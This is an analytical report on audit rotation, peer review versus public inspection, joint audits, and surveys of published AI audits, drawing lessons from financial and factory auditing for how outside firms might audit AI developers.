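Since June 2016, the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to replace their lead audit partner after at most seven years and their audit firm after at most ten. Under Regulation 537/2014, member states may extend the firm's limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. A firm that reaches its limit cannot audit the company again for four years.

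Italy has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975. South Korea required this from 2006 to 2010, then went back to requiring rotation of only the lead partner.

### Why voluntary changes mislead

Most companies can change auditors before they have to, and the quality of an audit can influence that decision, so comparing companies that changed with those that didn't can be misleading. Suppose 100 companies hire auditors, half of them strict and half lenient. Every year, the companies dismiss a fifth of the remaining strict auditors and keep all the lenient ones. After five years, about 16 strict auditors and 50 lenient ones remain. Three-quarters of the long-serving auditors are then lenient, although no auditor's standards have changed. The opposite bias can arise if auditors resign from companies with dubious accounts.

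*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) reports signs of such selection among lead partners. It uses confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 American clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. Of the 3,852 changes of lead partner, 38% came before the five-year limit. Some of these early changes had an ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion. In the year before the unexplained ones, clients were more likely to restate (correct) their published accounts, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find faults in the audit. Audit firms had apparently removed some partners after poor work. A better audit after such a change would show the benefit of replacing a bad partner rather than of replacing every partner on schedule.

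The reason for the change seems to matter in Italy too. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2009), in *Auditor tenure and auditor change*, found that audit quality tended to improve when a company chose to change audit firms and to worsen when the law forced the change. Yet Florio's review includes 80 studies that deal only with firm rotation, and 52 of them come from countries that have never required it. Many of these 52 use an auditor's years with a client as a substitute for mandatory rotation, which exposes them to the selection problem.

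### When the lead partner must change

The best evidence for lead rotation comes from China. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that audit adjustments, which are corrections auditors make to a client's draft accounts before publication, were more frequent in an outgoing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Supporters of rotation would predict this, since the outgoing partner expects a successor to read the file and the successor is new to it. Adjustments are a good measure of audit quality because the auditor has to find an error and then insist on correcting it.

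Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a forced change of partner. The improvement was largest in provinces where the legal system was weak and no small group of firms dominated auditing. In provinces where a few large firms dominated, rotation did not help. AI auditing resembles those provinces, although they may also have differed from the others in ways that don't apply to AI.

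Gipper and colleagues found almost no effect in the United States. They tracked several measures of quality over each partner's term, including restatements, warnings that a client might fail, and inspectors' findings. The only clear change was that companies were more likely to announce a restatement in the first two years after a new partner arrived, which may mean the new partner had found old mistakes.

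The study also measured discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates and that the company's ordinary business doesn't explain. Unusually large ones can be a sign of manipulated accounts. The study could have detected a change of 0.09% of a client's assets for each year of a partner's term, or $900,000 for a company with assets of $1 billion, so a much larger effect is unlikely.

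But these results do not show that long tenure is harmless. The law limited partners to five years, and Gipper and colleagues suggest that this may be short enough to prevent a serious decline. The study therefore has no evidence on partners who stay for 15 years. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), has the same conclusions.

Lead rotation also had costs for audit firms, because audits in a new partner's first year took more hours and earned lower fees. Fees then rose and hours fell over the rest of the term. The first-year discount was clear only in cities where audit firms competed strongly, probably because clients there could threaten to leave.

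At large clients, firms seem to have prepared for the change by having the next partner shadow the outgoing one, sometimes starting up to two years ahead. The new partner then needed no extra hours in the first year. Shadowing may explain why rotation caused so little disruption, but it may also give the successor a less fresh view of the audit, since they may pick up the outgoing partner's blind spots.

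### When the whole firm must change

The evidence for firm rotation is weaker. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found that new firms in Italy gave clients a discount and then more than recovered it through higher fees. They also found that the quality of audited profit figures was lower in the first three years after a forced change than later in the firm's tenure.

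This could be because new firms were still learning, but the Italian system also gave them a reason to please the client. A firm served a three-year term that the client could renew twice, so it had to win reappointment after three years and again after six. After nine years it had to leave. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2013) found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* that quality was lower in the first two terms than in the third. Zanella, who summarised the study for Bocconi University, attributes this to the firm's wish for reappointment.

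A firm in its third term also has six years of experience with the client, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. A single fixed term would be better than several renewable ones if reappointment is the problem, but if the problem is that a new firm has to learn about the client, it needs a long term or a careful handover.

South Korea required listed companies to disclose audit fees and hours, which made its short experiment with mandatory rotation easier to study. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014), in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, compared forced changes of auditor with audits before the rule and with voluntary changes after it. Audit quality, measured by discretionary accruals, did not change significantly. Choi, Lim and Mali (2017), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality*, concluded that the policy had failed in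 its aim. They found signs of better quality when a company moved from a smaller firm to one of the four largest, so the choice of new auditor may matter more than the change itself.

Gipper and colleagues studied 431 cases in which American companies switched audit firms. In the first year after a switch, the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls, but PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find fault with its audit. The new firms may have been more willing to report problems while doing worse audits overall. However, the switches were voluntary, so unusual clients could explain both results.

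The EU's reform should eventually provide much better evidence, but Florio's search of the literature up to 2022 found no study of Europe after the reform. It is also unclear whether requiring two kinds of rotation is better than requiring one. Pettinicchio (2020) explains in *Empirical evidence* that requiring both could bring fresh eyes more often but give auditors less reason to learn about the client.

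Of the 128 studies in Florio's review, 43 were favourable to mandatory rotation, 41 were unfavourable, 33 were neutral and 11 were mixed. These totals combine lead rotation with firm rotation, and opinion surveys with studies of company accounts, so they are a poor guide to any particular rule.

### Factory auditors who come back

Factory inspections show what happens when the same auditor returns to a site. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 for brands that bought from the factories. Its auditors looked for violations such as child labour, blocked exits and pay below the minimum wage.

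The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so selection is less of a problem than when clients choose their own. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the tendency of later audits to find fewer problems. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

Nobody knows how many violations there really were. Returning auditors may have missed some, kept quiet about others, or sensibly ignored trivial ones. The difference between new and returning auditors was also small compared with other influences. Audits found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand. Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations found. If the best-trained member of a new team had taken two fewer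 courses than the best-trained member of the old one, that would cancel nearly all the benefit of bringing in new auditors.

Short and colleagues recommend that brands ask for regular rotation of the auditors who visit a factory. Rules that require changing the audit firm itself are rarer outside finance, though they mention that California makes companies switch to a new firm every six years to verify their greenhouse gas emissions.

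Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms did not prevent false readings under the old rules. When a firm reached the limit, the plant hired and paid another, which had the same reason to please it.

### How long is five years in AI?

The limits used in finance would do little for AI audits in the near future. If a developer hires its first auditor in December 2026, a five-year limit would not force a change of lead auditor until the end of 2031. A ten-year limit, which the EU has adopted for audits of very large online platforms, would let the same firm stay until the end of 2036. The developer will probably have replaced its models many times by then.

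AI models change rapidly, which makes some of an auditor's knowledge less valuable. A list of prompts that get past one model's safeguards may be useless against the next model, so a new auditor loses little by not having it. Knowledge of the company lasts longer, such as where the developer keeps its training records and which employees understand them. A successor to METR at Anthropic would have to learn for itself much of what METR's staff learned in their eleven weeks there.

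Familiarity may also develop faster in AI auditing than in accounting. The typical lead partner in the American data spent 293 hours a year on a client. An evaluator who works full-time inside an AI company passes that total in about eight weeks. A limit based on the number of audits, or on months spent at the developer, would make more sense than one copied from accounting.

### Five firms and six developers

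Firm rotation also requires enough firms. When a developer has to change firms, it cannot use the outgoing one or any earlier one that is still serving its break. If every firm stays for the full term, the number of firms on a break at each change is

firms on a break = length of break ÷ length of term, rounded up

Suppose five firms are qualified to audit six developers, the number of companies in the White House accord. Each developer also can't use one of the five firms because it buys consulting from that firm. The table shows how many firms a developer can choose from once the rule has been in force for several terms.

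| Longest term | Break | Firms on a break | Eligible firms out of five | Eligible firms after one conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 years | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 years | 5 years | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 years | 5 years | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 years | 5 years | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 year | 5 years | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The EU's limits leave a developer with three firms. With one-year terms, it would use all four conflict-free firms in the first four years and have none left to hire in the fifth.

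Two-year terms can leave a developer without an auditor even when one firm is still eligible, because each firm can do only a limited number of audits. Suppose each of the five firms can audit two developers at a time, which gives room for ten audits when only six are needed. Suppose also that firm D sells consulting to three of the developers, and that each of those three has used firms A, B and C in the first six years. All three now need firm E, which can take only two. The third is left without an auditor, even though other firms have spare staff.

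An overseer could avoid this by planning the assignments several years ahead, but developers that choose their own auditors have no reason to coordinate. Two-year terms would also mean three handovers a year across the six developers, compared with about one every 20 months under a ten-year limit.

A shorter break would leave more firms eligible. With two-year terms and a two-year break, only the outgoing firm is unavailable. But two firms could then alternate as a developer's auditor indefinitely, and each would have a reason to review the other's files leniently. With only five firms, this leniency could arise even without an agreement, because if firm A takes over a developer from firm B, B may soon take over another developer from A.

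Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some necessary expertise could subcontract or form a consortium. This would also make rotation easier, because a new firm could lead the audit while specialists in areas such as biological weapons stayed on. The specialists would still become familiar with the developer, so they would need their own term limit.

### Four ways to rotate

Rotating the lead auditor avoids the shortage of firms, because the successor can come from the same firm. It deals with personal friendships and habits, but not with the firm's incentive to keep the client. A small evaluation group may have only one person who can lead an audit of a particular developer. It could prepare a second person by having them shadow one full audit, which might take months instead of the two years large accounting firms sometimes allow.

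A cheaper option is to keep the lead and rotate only the second reviewer, who examines the work before the auditor issues its conclusion. In the American data, the typical review partner spent 51 hours a year on a client, about a sixth of the lead partner's time, so a replacement has much less to relearn. In the running case, a new reviewer could read the plan for the 200 evaluations each year and ask why none of them covers sabotage. But the reviewer depends on what the lead has put in the file, and BF Borgers fabricated the reviewer's approval.

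A ban on consecutive leadership would stop anyone from leading two audits of the same developer in a row. If every major model were audited, the lead could change several times a year. Two people in one firm could take turns, so the firm would keep its knowledge of the developer and each file would soon get a new reader. But each would always inherit the other's work, which again encourages them to be lenient. Choosing the next lead at random from three or more people would make it less certain that leniency would be returned. The ban is the least tested option, since the studies of China and the United States concern partners who lead for several years at a time.

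The table compares the four options for a market with about five qualified firms. The ratings are judgements.

| Option | Makes personal familiarity less likely? | Makes the firm less dependent on the client? | Knowledge lost at each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead rotation | Yes | No | Moderate, and less with shadowing |
| Firm rotation | Yes | Only towards the end of a term that the client can't renew | High |
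| Rotating only the second reviewer | For the reviewer, not the lead | No, unless the reviewer comes from another firm | Low |
| Ban on consecutive leadership | Partly, because the same people may return | No | Low, if the same few people take turns |

A ban on leading consecutive audits, combined with a new reviewer from another firm each year, would suit a market this small. Firm rotation would become more practical as the number of auditors grows. With three-year terms, a five-year break before a firm can return, and one firm per developer excluded by a conflict of interest, the market would need six qualified firms to give each developer a choice of three, and more if some were fully booked.

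Under any of these rules, the new lead should write down the risks to be tested, and do so before opening the predecessor's files. A new lead who starts from last year's list of 200 evaluations is likely to overlook the same risks as the person who wrote it. FBI examiners now follow a similar order, studying a crime-scene fingerprint before they see a suspect's.

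## Peer review between audit firms compared with public inspection

For about 25 years, American audit firms checked one another's work through peer review. After Enron collapsed, Congress gave the job of checking listed companies' auditors to a public inspector, the PCAOB. Researchers can therefore compare the two systems within the same profession.

### How accountants reviewed each other

In 1977, after a series of accounting scandals, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) set up a section for firms that audited listed companies. Members had to have a peer review every three years. The profession paid for a supervisor, the Public Oversight Board. The board's last annual report (2002) describes how outside accountants tested whether each firm followed its own quality control system.

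An audit firm could pick another firm to review it, ask the AICPA to appoint a review team, or turn to an association of audit firms. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. Firms picked by the firm under review carried out 914 of them, associations carried out 73, and AICPA teams carried out 14. The AICPA forbade two firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no breaches. That rule blocks the simplest form of mutual leniency, although three firms could still review each other in a circle.

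Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of audit files to check whether the firm protected its independence, trained its people, chose its clients carefully, did its audits properly and monitored itself. They did not redo any audit work, so a firm could hide weaknesses by tidying its files and coaching its staff. They also could not examine any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, which excluded many of the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

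The review ended in a public opinion on the whole firm. A clean opinion meant that the reviewer had found no significant weaknesses. An unmodified opinion could still list weaknesses that were significant but not serious. Serious weaknesses led to a modified opinion, and very serious ones to an adverse opinion. In one adverse case, five of the six audits the reviewer sampled were substandard.

### Deloitte reviews Andersen

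In 2001 Deloitte reviewed 240 of Andersen's audits and found "reasonable assurance" that the firm's quality controls met professional standards, according to *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* (Los Angeles Times). Deloitte had just completed the review when Enron went bankrupt, and it wanted to do more work on the issues the collapse raised (*Deloitte to review Enron audit*, Accountancy Age, 2001), so it extended the review to Andersen's Houston office. *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (Accountancy Age, 2002) lists the faults Deloitte found, including poor documentation on some audits and shortcomings in how Andersen communicated with clients' audit committees, but Deloitte's opinion was still unmodified.

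Deloitte may have been honest. It was judging the quality controls of a very large firm, and one disastrous audit can go unnoticed among many sound ones. The Houston partners' dependence on Enron would not have appeared in a quality control manual either. But SEC staff had concluded that peer reviewers of the five largest firms often ignored mistakes in their final assessments, according to CNN (2002). The Public Oversight Board reported that critics described the system as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". The Board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002.

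### Did the opinions mean anything?

The evidence from smaller firms is more favourable to peer review. Hilary and Lennox reasoned that if peer review opinions were informative, clients would leave firms with bad opinions and join firms with good ones. They counted the listed clients each firm gained and lost in the following year, excluding Andersen.

| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
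|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 13% | 6% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% | 14% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 5% | 29% |

Hilary and Lennox found no sign that clients were already leaving bad firms in the year before the opinions came out. Clients also responded only to weaknesses that they could not have seen, such as a firm's failure to keep a list of companies in which its staff must not invest. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have clients whom the SEC had disciplined over misleading accounts, though the SEC might have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate.

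Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, tested whether peer review results were linked to actual audit quality rather than to clients' opinion of it. They used confidential data from a company that insures audit firms against lawsuits. Firms with unfavourable reviews were more likely to overwork their staff and accept risky clients.

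Gunny and Zhang reached a less favourable conclusion in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*. They found that clients of firms with bad peer reviews did not have significantly less reliable profit figures, but that clients' figures were less reliable when PCAOB inspectors had reported breaches of accounting rules.

Firms also shopped for lenient reviewers. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, studied 907 cases in which they could identify a firm's previous reviewer. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms (69%) changed reviewer, compared with 32% of the others. A reviewer who wanted repeat business therefore had a reason to be lenient, as an auditor does with a client.

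These findings are compatible, because reviewers can rank firms correctly and still be too generous to all of them. Only 4% of the opinions in Hilary and Lennox's sample were modified or adverse. The PCAOB seems to have trusted the ranking, since it began its inspections with the firms that had done worst in peer review. Among inspected firms that already had a peer review, 12% had a modified or adverse opinion in 2004, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in 2006 and 2007.

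Who did the review also mattered. Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers gave worse opinions to their competitors, meaning firms within 50 miles or, for national firms, other national firms. This is probably because reviewers who were not competitors were too lenient. Competitors may instead have exaggerated faults to win clients, but firms could publicly dispute a review and none in the sample did. The AICPA's own teams were also harsher than the associations' teams, although 14 reviews are too few to prove much. For AI auditors, both findings favour having an outsider assign the reviewer and choosing a competitor where possible. In a market of five firms, a competitor would still have to worry about retaliation, as the theory of mutual leniency predicts.

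### How the public inspector works

The PCAOB employs its own inspectors and pays them from fees on listed companies and brokers, so audit firms neither choose nor pay them. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. Six firms currently get annual inspections.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed parts of 64 audits. They picked 48 because of their risks and 12 at random. A team that studies current concerns, such as work outsourced to offshore centres, picked the other four. Three of the 64 audits, all from the risk-based group, were seriously deficient.

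None of the 12 randomly selected audits had a serious deficiency, and neither did any of the 12 from the year before. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a firm with serious deficiencies in 10% of its audits would still have about an 8% chance of passing 24 random inspections.

Inspectors see the auditor's file and the client's public disclosures, but they have no direct access to the client's managers or books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong. A public inspector of AI auditors could learn more by replaying some of the evaluations.

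The public part of the report describes each seriously deficient audit but identifies the client only as "Issuer A" or "Issuer B". It also lists lesser breaches of standards and of independence rules. By law, criticisms of the firm's quality control system stay secret if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. If it does not, the board can publish them, as the PCAOB (2026) did with one firm in March.

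This secrecy gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it makes the reports less useful to clients. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 inspection reports published by the end of 2007 and found that reported deficiencies did not predict which firms would gain or lose clients. They think this is because the reports omit the quality control criticisms and give the firm no overall rating. Peer reviewers published both. Peer review may therefore have been more lenient than public inspection while giving clients more information.

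### Fewer deficiencies, or softer inspectors?

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its latest results for the six largest firms. The table, based on *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (Ho and Flook, 2026), gives the share of inspected audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
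|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| The four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB expected a rate of 39% for 2024. In 2025, inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

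EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He puts the odds of the four firms' improvement between 2024 and 2025 happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and notes that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the previous year's improvement, but said nothing about this larger one.

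Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. The four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. That would make sense if some firms had challenged their findings. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of any decisions about removing findings.

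Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. Low rates are also possible without political interference. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that the four firms' combined rate was 12% in 2020 and Deloitte's was 4%. The PCAOB warns against comparing years because it inspects a different mix of audits each time. The odds Kramer calculates can rule out luck, but they can't distinguish better audits from easier selections or more lenient inspectors. A second team could test for leniency by reinspecting some of the 2024 and 2025 files without seeing the first team's findings.

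### A board that the government can replace

The suspicion is plausible because the PCAOB has lost much of its political protection. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 5* (2025) warned that the SEC can apparently dismiss the board's members without giving a reason. The SEC has since removed four of the five, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

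The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties halved to about $17.6 million. One law firm has told audit firms there has never been a better time to challenge inspection findings.

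A public inspector is therefore free of the audit firms' control but depends on the government. A public inspector of AI auditors would need secure funding and protection from dismissal to keep to a promised inspection rate.

### Does inspection improve audits?

Deficiency rates cannot answer this, because the inspectors produce them. Three studies use other evidence.

Some governments, including China's, had refused to let the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspect audit firms on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016) used this to compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had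 not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes it less likely that other differences between the countries explain the result.

DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that when inspectors identified more deficiencies in a firm's audits of companies' financial controls, the firm went on to declare more clients' controls ineffective. Auditors gave more of these extra verdicts to clients whose accounts did contain errors, so the verdicts were not just defensive. Audit fees also rose, probably because the firms were doing more work.

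Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) studied investors instead of auditors. The new system reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial years ended and when inspectors first visited their auditors. Once a company came under the system, its share price responded more strongly to news about its profits, which suggests that investors found the figures more credible. Investors can be wrong, so this is weaker evidence of better audits than that from the other two studies.

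These results fit Lennox and Pittman's finding that clients ignored inspection reports, because inspections can make every firm more careful without helping anyone tell the firms apart. None of the three studies compares public inspection with a well-run peer review, so they can't show how much of the benefit depends on the inspector being public.

### Faults in the audit or in the file

Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, argues that inspectors focus on whether auditors documented their procedures, not on whether audits catch serious errors. She points out that deficiency rates rose while companies corrected their accounts less often, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). She would transfer the board's powers to the SEC or, failing that, have inspectors judge firms' quality control systems instead of individual audits.

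There is good evidence that the deficiencies are more than missing paperwork. Lennox and Pittman cite a study by Hermanson and colleagues of 316 early inspection reports on small firms. In that study, 80% of the deficiencies in audit work came from too little testing of the client's figures, and according to 22 of the reports, the client had corrected its accounts because of the inspection. Aobdia (2019) used confidential inspection data and found that audits with deficiencies were more likely to involve accounts that the company later corrected.

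Ho's comparison with corrected accounts is also hard to interpret. Corrections would become rarer if inspections made audits better, but also if companies and auditors became less willing to admit mistakes. Her criticism is strongest where an auditor did the work but failed to record it. An inspector who has only the file can't tell whether the auditor did the work.

The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is already moving in the direction Ho recommends. In a June 2026 speech, he promised inspections that concentrate more on quality control systems (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports his argument that inspectors can't get a complete view of a firm's system from a small, unrepresentative sample of audits. The audit industry agrees that current inspection findings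 do not measure a firm's overall quality (Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026)).

A new standard for these systems, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. The SEC approved amendments to it in November, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026). The board had proposed amendments in June to make the standard cheaper to follow, for instance by no longer requiring the largest firms to have an outsider help oversee their quality control.

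A speech in the PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets* welcomes more attention to quality control but warns that reviewing individual audits may be what has improved them most. The old peer reviews are another reason for caution, because they also concentrated on quality control systems, and Andersen's passed. An inspector of AI auditors should keep reviewing individual audits, because a firm can have an excellent manual and ignore it for its most important client.

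### Two firms sign one opinion

In a joint audit, two firms audit the same client and sign a single opinion. France requires this for companies that publish group accounts. The firms divide the work, and each reviews the other's part before they sign. If they disagree, they must say so in the report. This review therefore happens before anyone relies on the audit, whereas peer review and inspection usually happen afterwards. A client that wants a favourable opinion also has to persuade two firms instead of one.

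But each firm may leave the hard work to the other. Suppose an extra test costs $60,000 and would save the auditors $100,000 in expected damages from a missed fault. A sole auditor would run the test. Two firms that share the damages equally would each save only $50,000, so neither would pay for the test alone. Both would gain by splitting the cost, but only if each can see that the other is doing its share. Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye (2014) showed in a theoretical model that this free-riding can make a joint audit by one large and one small firm worse than an audit by one large firm alone.

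The French evidence is mixed. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009) found the fewest signs of inflated profits in companies audited by two of the four largest firms, more in those audited by one of the four and a smaller firm, and the most in those audited by two smaller firms. But every company in the study had a joint audit, so this shows only that the choice of firms matters. André, Broye, Pong and Schatt (2016) compared France with Britain and Italy, where one auditor is enough. French companies paid higher fees, but their profit figures were no more reliable.

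Denmark stopped requiring joint audits for listed companies in 2005, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Holm and Thinggaard (2014) found that companies that switched to one auditor paid lower fees in the short term, but only if one of their two firms had previously done most of the work. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) found no sign that joint audits had been better than single audits. But companies could choose whether to keep their second auditor, so those that did may have differed from those that did not.

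Joint audits also lack the separate reports that make Kofman and Lawarrée's pair of auditors effective. Joint auditors settle their differences before they sign, and outsiders usually see only the agreed opinion.

An AI audit could combine the two designs. In the running case, an overseer could give each of two firms 110 of the 200 evaluations, with 20 in common, without telling them which 20. The firms would seal their scores before comparing them. This would take 220 runs instead of 200, and if a firm invented one score, there would be an 18% chance that the other firm had also run that evaluation. Either firm could still leave the search for missing tests to the other, so the overseer could require each to submit its own list of risks before they divide the work.

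## What surveys and reviews of published AI audits show

No public body inspects AI auditors' files the way the PCAOB inspects accountants', so researchers have had to rely on what AI auditors say about their work and on the reports that the auditors and their clients publish.

### What auditors told researchers

Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) published the first broad survey of AI auditing in *Who Audits the Auditors? Recommendations from a field scan*. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations who did AI audits or closely related work, received 152 replies to an anonymous questionnaire, and interviewed leading practitioners. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. Their experience included hiring, social media, insurance and credit, so the survey describes the field before audits of today's most capable models.

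Almost all respondents (95%) said the law should require audits, and 82% wanted it to require disclosure of the results. They disagreed about how much to disclose, with 42% favouring release of the full code, method and results, and 39% favouring release of only the key figures. Official accreditation of auditors was among the least popular of 13 proposals, and 75 respondents ranked it last.

Few auditors practised the openness that most respondents wanted. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven provided some documentation and only four linked to results. Several cited client confidentiality. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing company ORCAA, said that if she demanded disclosure, clients "simply won't hire me". The true numbers may be higher, since the questionnaire was anonymous and a link to a published audit could have identified the respondent.

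An outsider could begin to re-judge the work of those four auditors, but repeating an audit would usually also require the auditor's own software, because only 7% of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools.

Interviews for *Audit Cards*, published three years later, suggest that there was still no formal way to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Three of the ten experts interviewed on evaluations of advanced AI said the field judges evaluators mainly by reputation and impressions of their work. Such impressions are a weak guide when false passes are rarely discovered.

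The researchers also scored how fully 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 disclosed the circumstances of the work, from 0 for no disclosure to 2 for full disclosure.

| What the report should disclose | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| Who chose and paid them | 0.15 |

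Developers wrote thirteen of the reports themselves. The other seven came from METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes, and all of them scored zero for disclosing who chose and paid the evaluators. These scores measure disclosure, so a report with a low score may still describe excellent tests. Some evaluators, including METR, have become more open since then.

Most of the 20 reports would be a poor basis for a replay. Only seven included anything specific about the evaluators' access, computing power or time, and none specified what change to the model would make the results out of date.

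### Audits without an auditor

Academic work on AI audits often doesn't say who the auditor is. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that dealt with whole AI systems, including how their parts work together and how people use them. Only 26 of the 58 (44.8%) used the word "auditor", usually without giving the auditor's position or qualifications. About two-thirds described audits in which several roles shared the work, so it was often unclear who led the audit and was responsible for the outcome. Rules that require a new lead auditor every few years can't work for audits that have no lead auditor.

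Thirty-eight of the documents (65.5%) proposed or outlined a method rather than applying an existing one. An outsider can criticise a proposal but has no results to replay. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and together the documents named 33 different qualities to assess. Two auditors could therefore assess different qualities of the same system and have no conclusions to compare.

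The review is a better guide to research than to commercial practice because Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases. They finished searching in November 2024 and excluded audits that looked only at a model. Such audits may be easier to repeat.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an outside auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, and must publish a summary. The main result is the impact ratio, which is the percentage of a group that the tool selects divided by the percentage for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law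 144 sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to job seekers from 13. The missing reports don't show that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The title refers to the problem that a missing report could mean the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is hiding the result.

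Several auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, in *Auditing Work*, that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. Yet *Null Compliance* found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so an employer's lawyers may prefer breaking the audit law to publishing one.

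Hidden results can badly mislead readers, even if every auditor is skilled and honest. Suppose half of 100 audited tools have a bad ratio, and employers publish nine in ten of the good results but only one in ten of the bad ones. Only 5 of the 50 published audits, or 10%, will then show a bad ratio.

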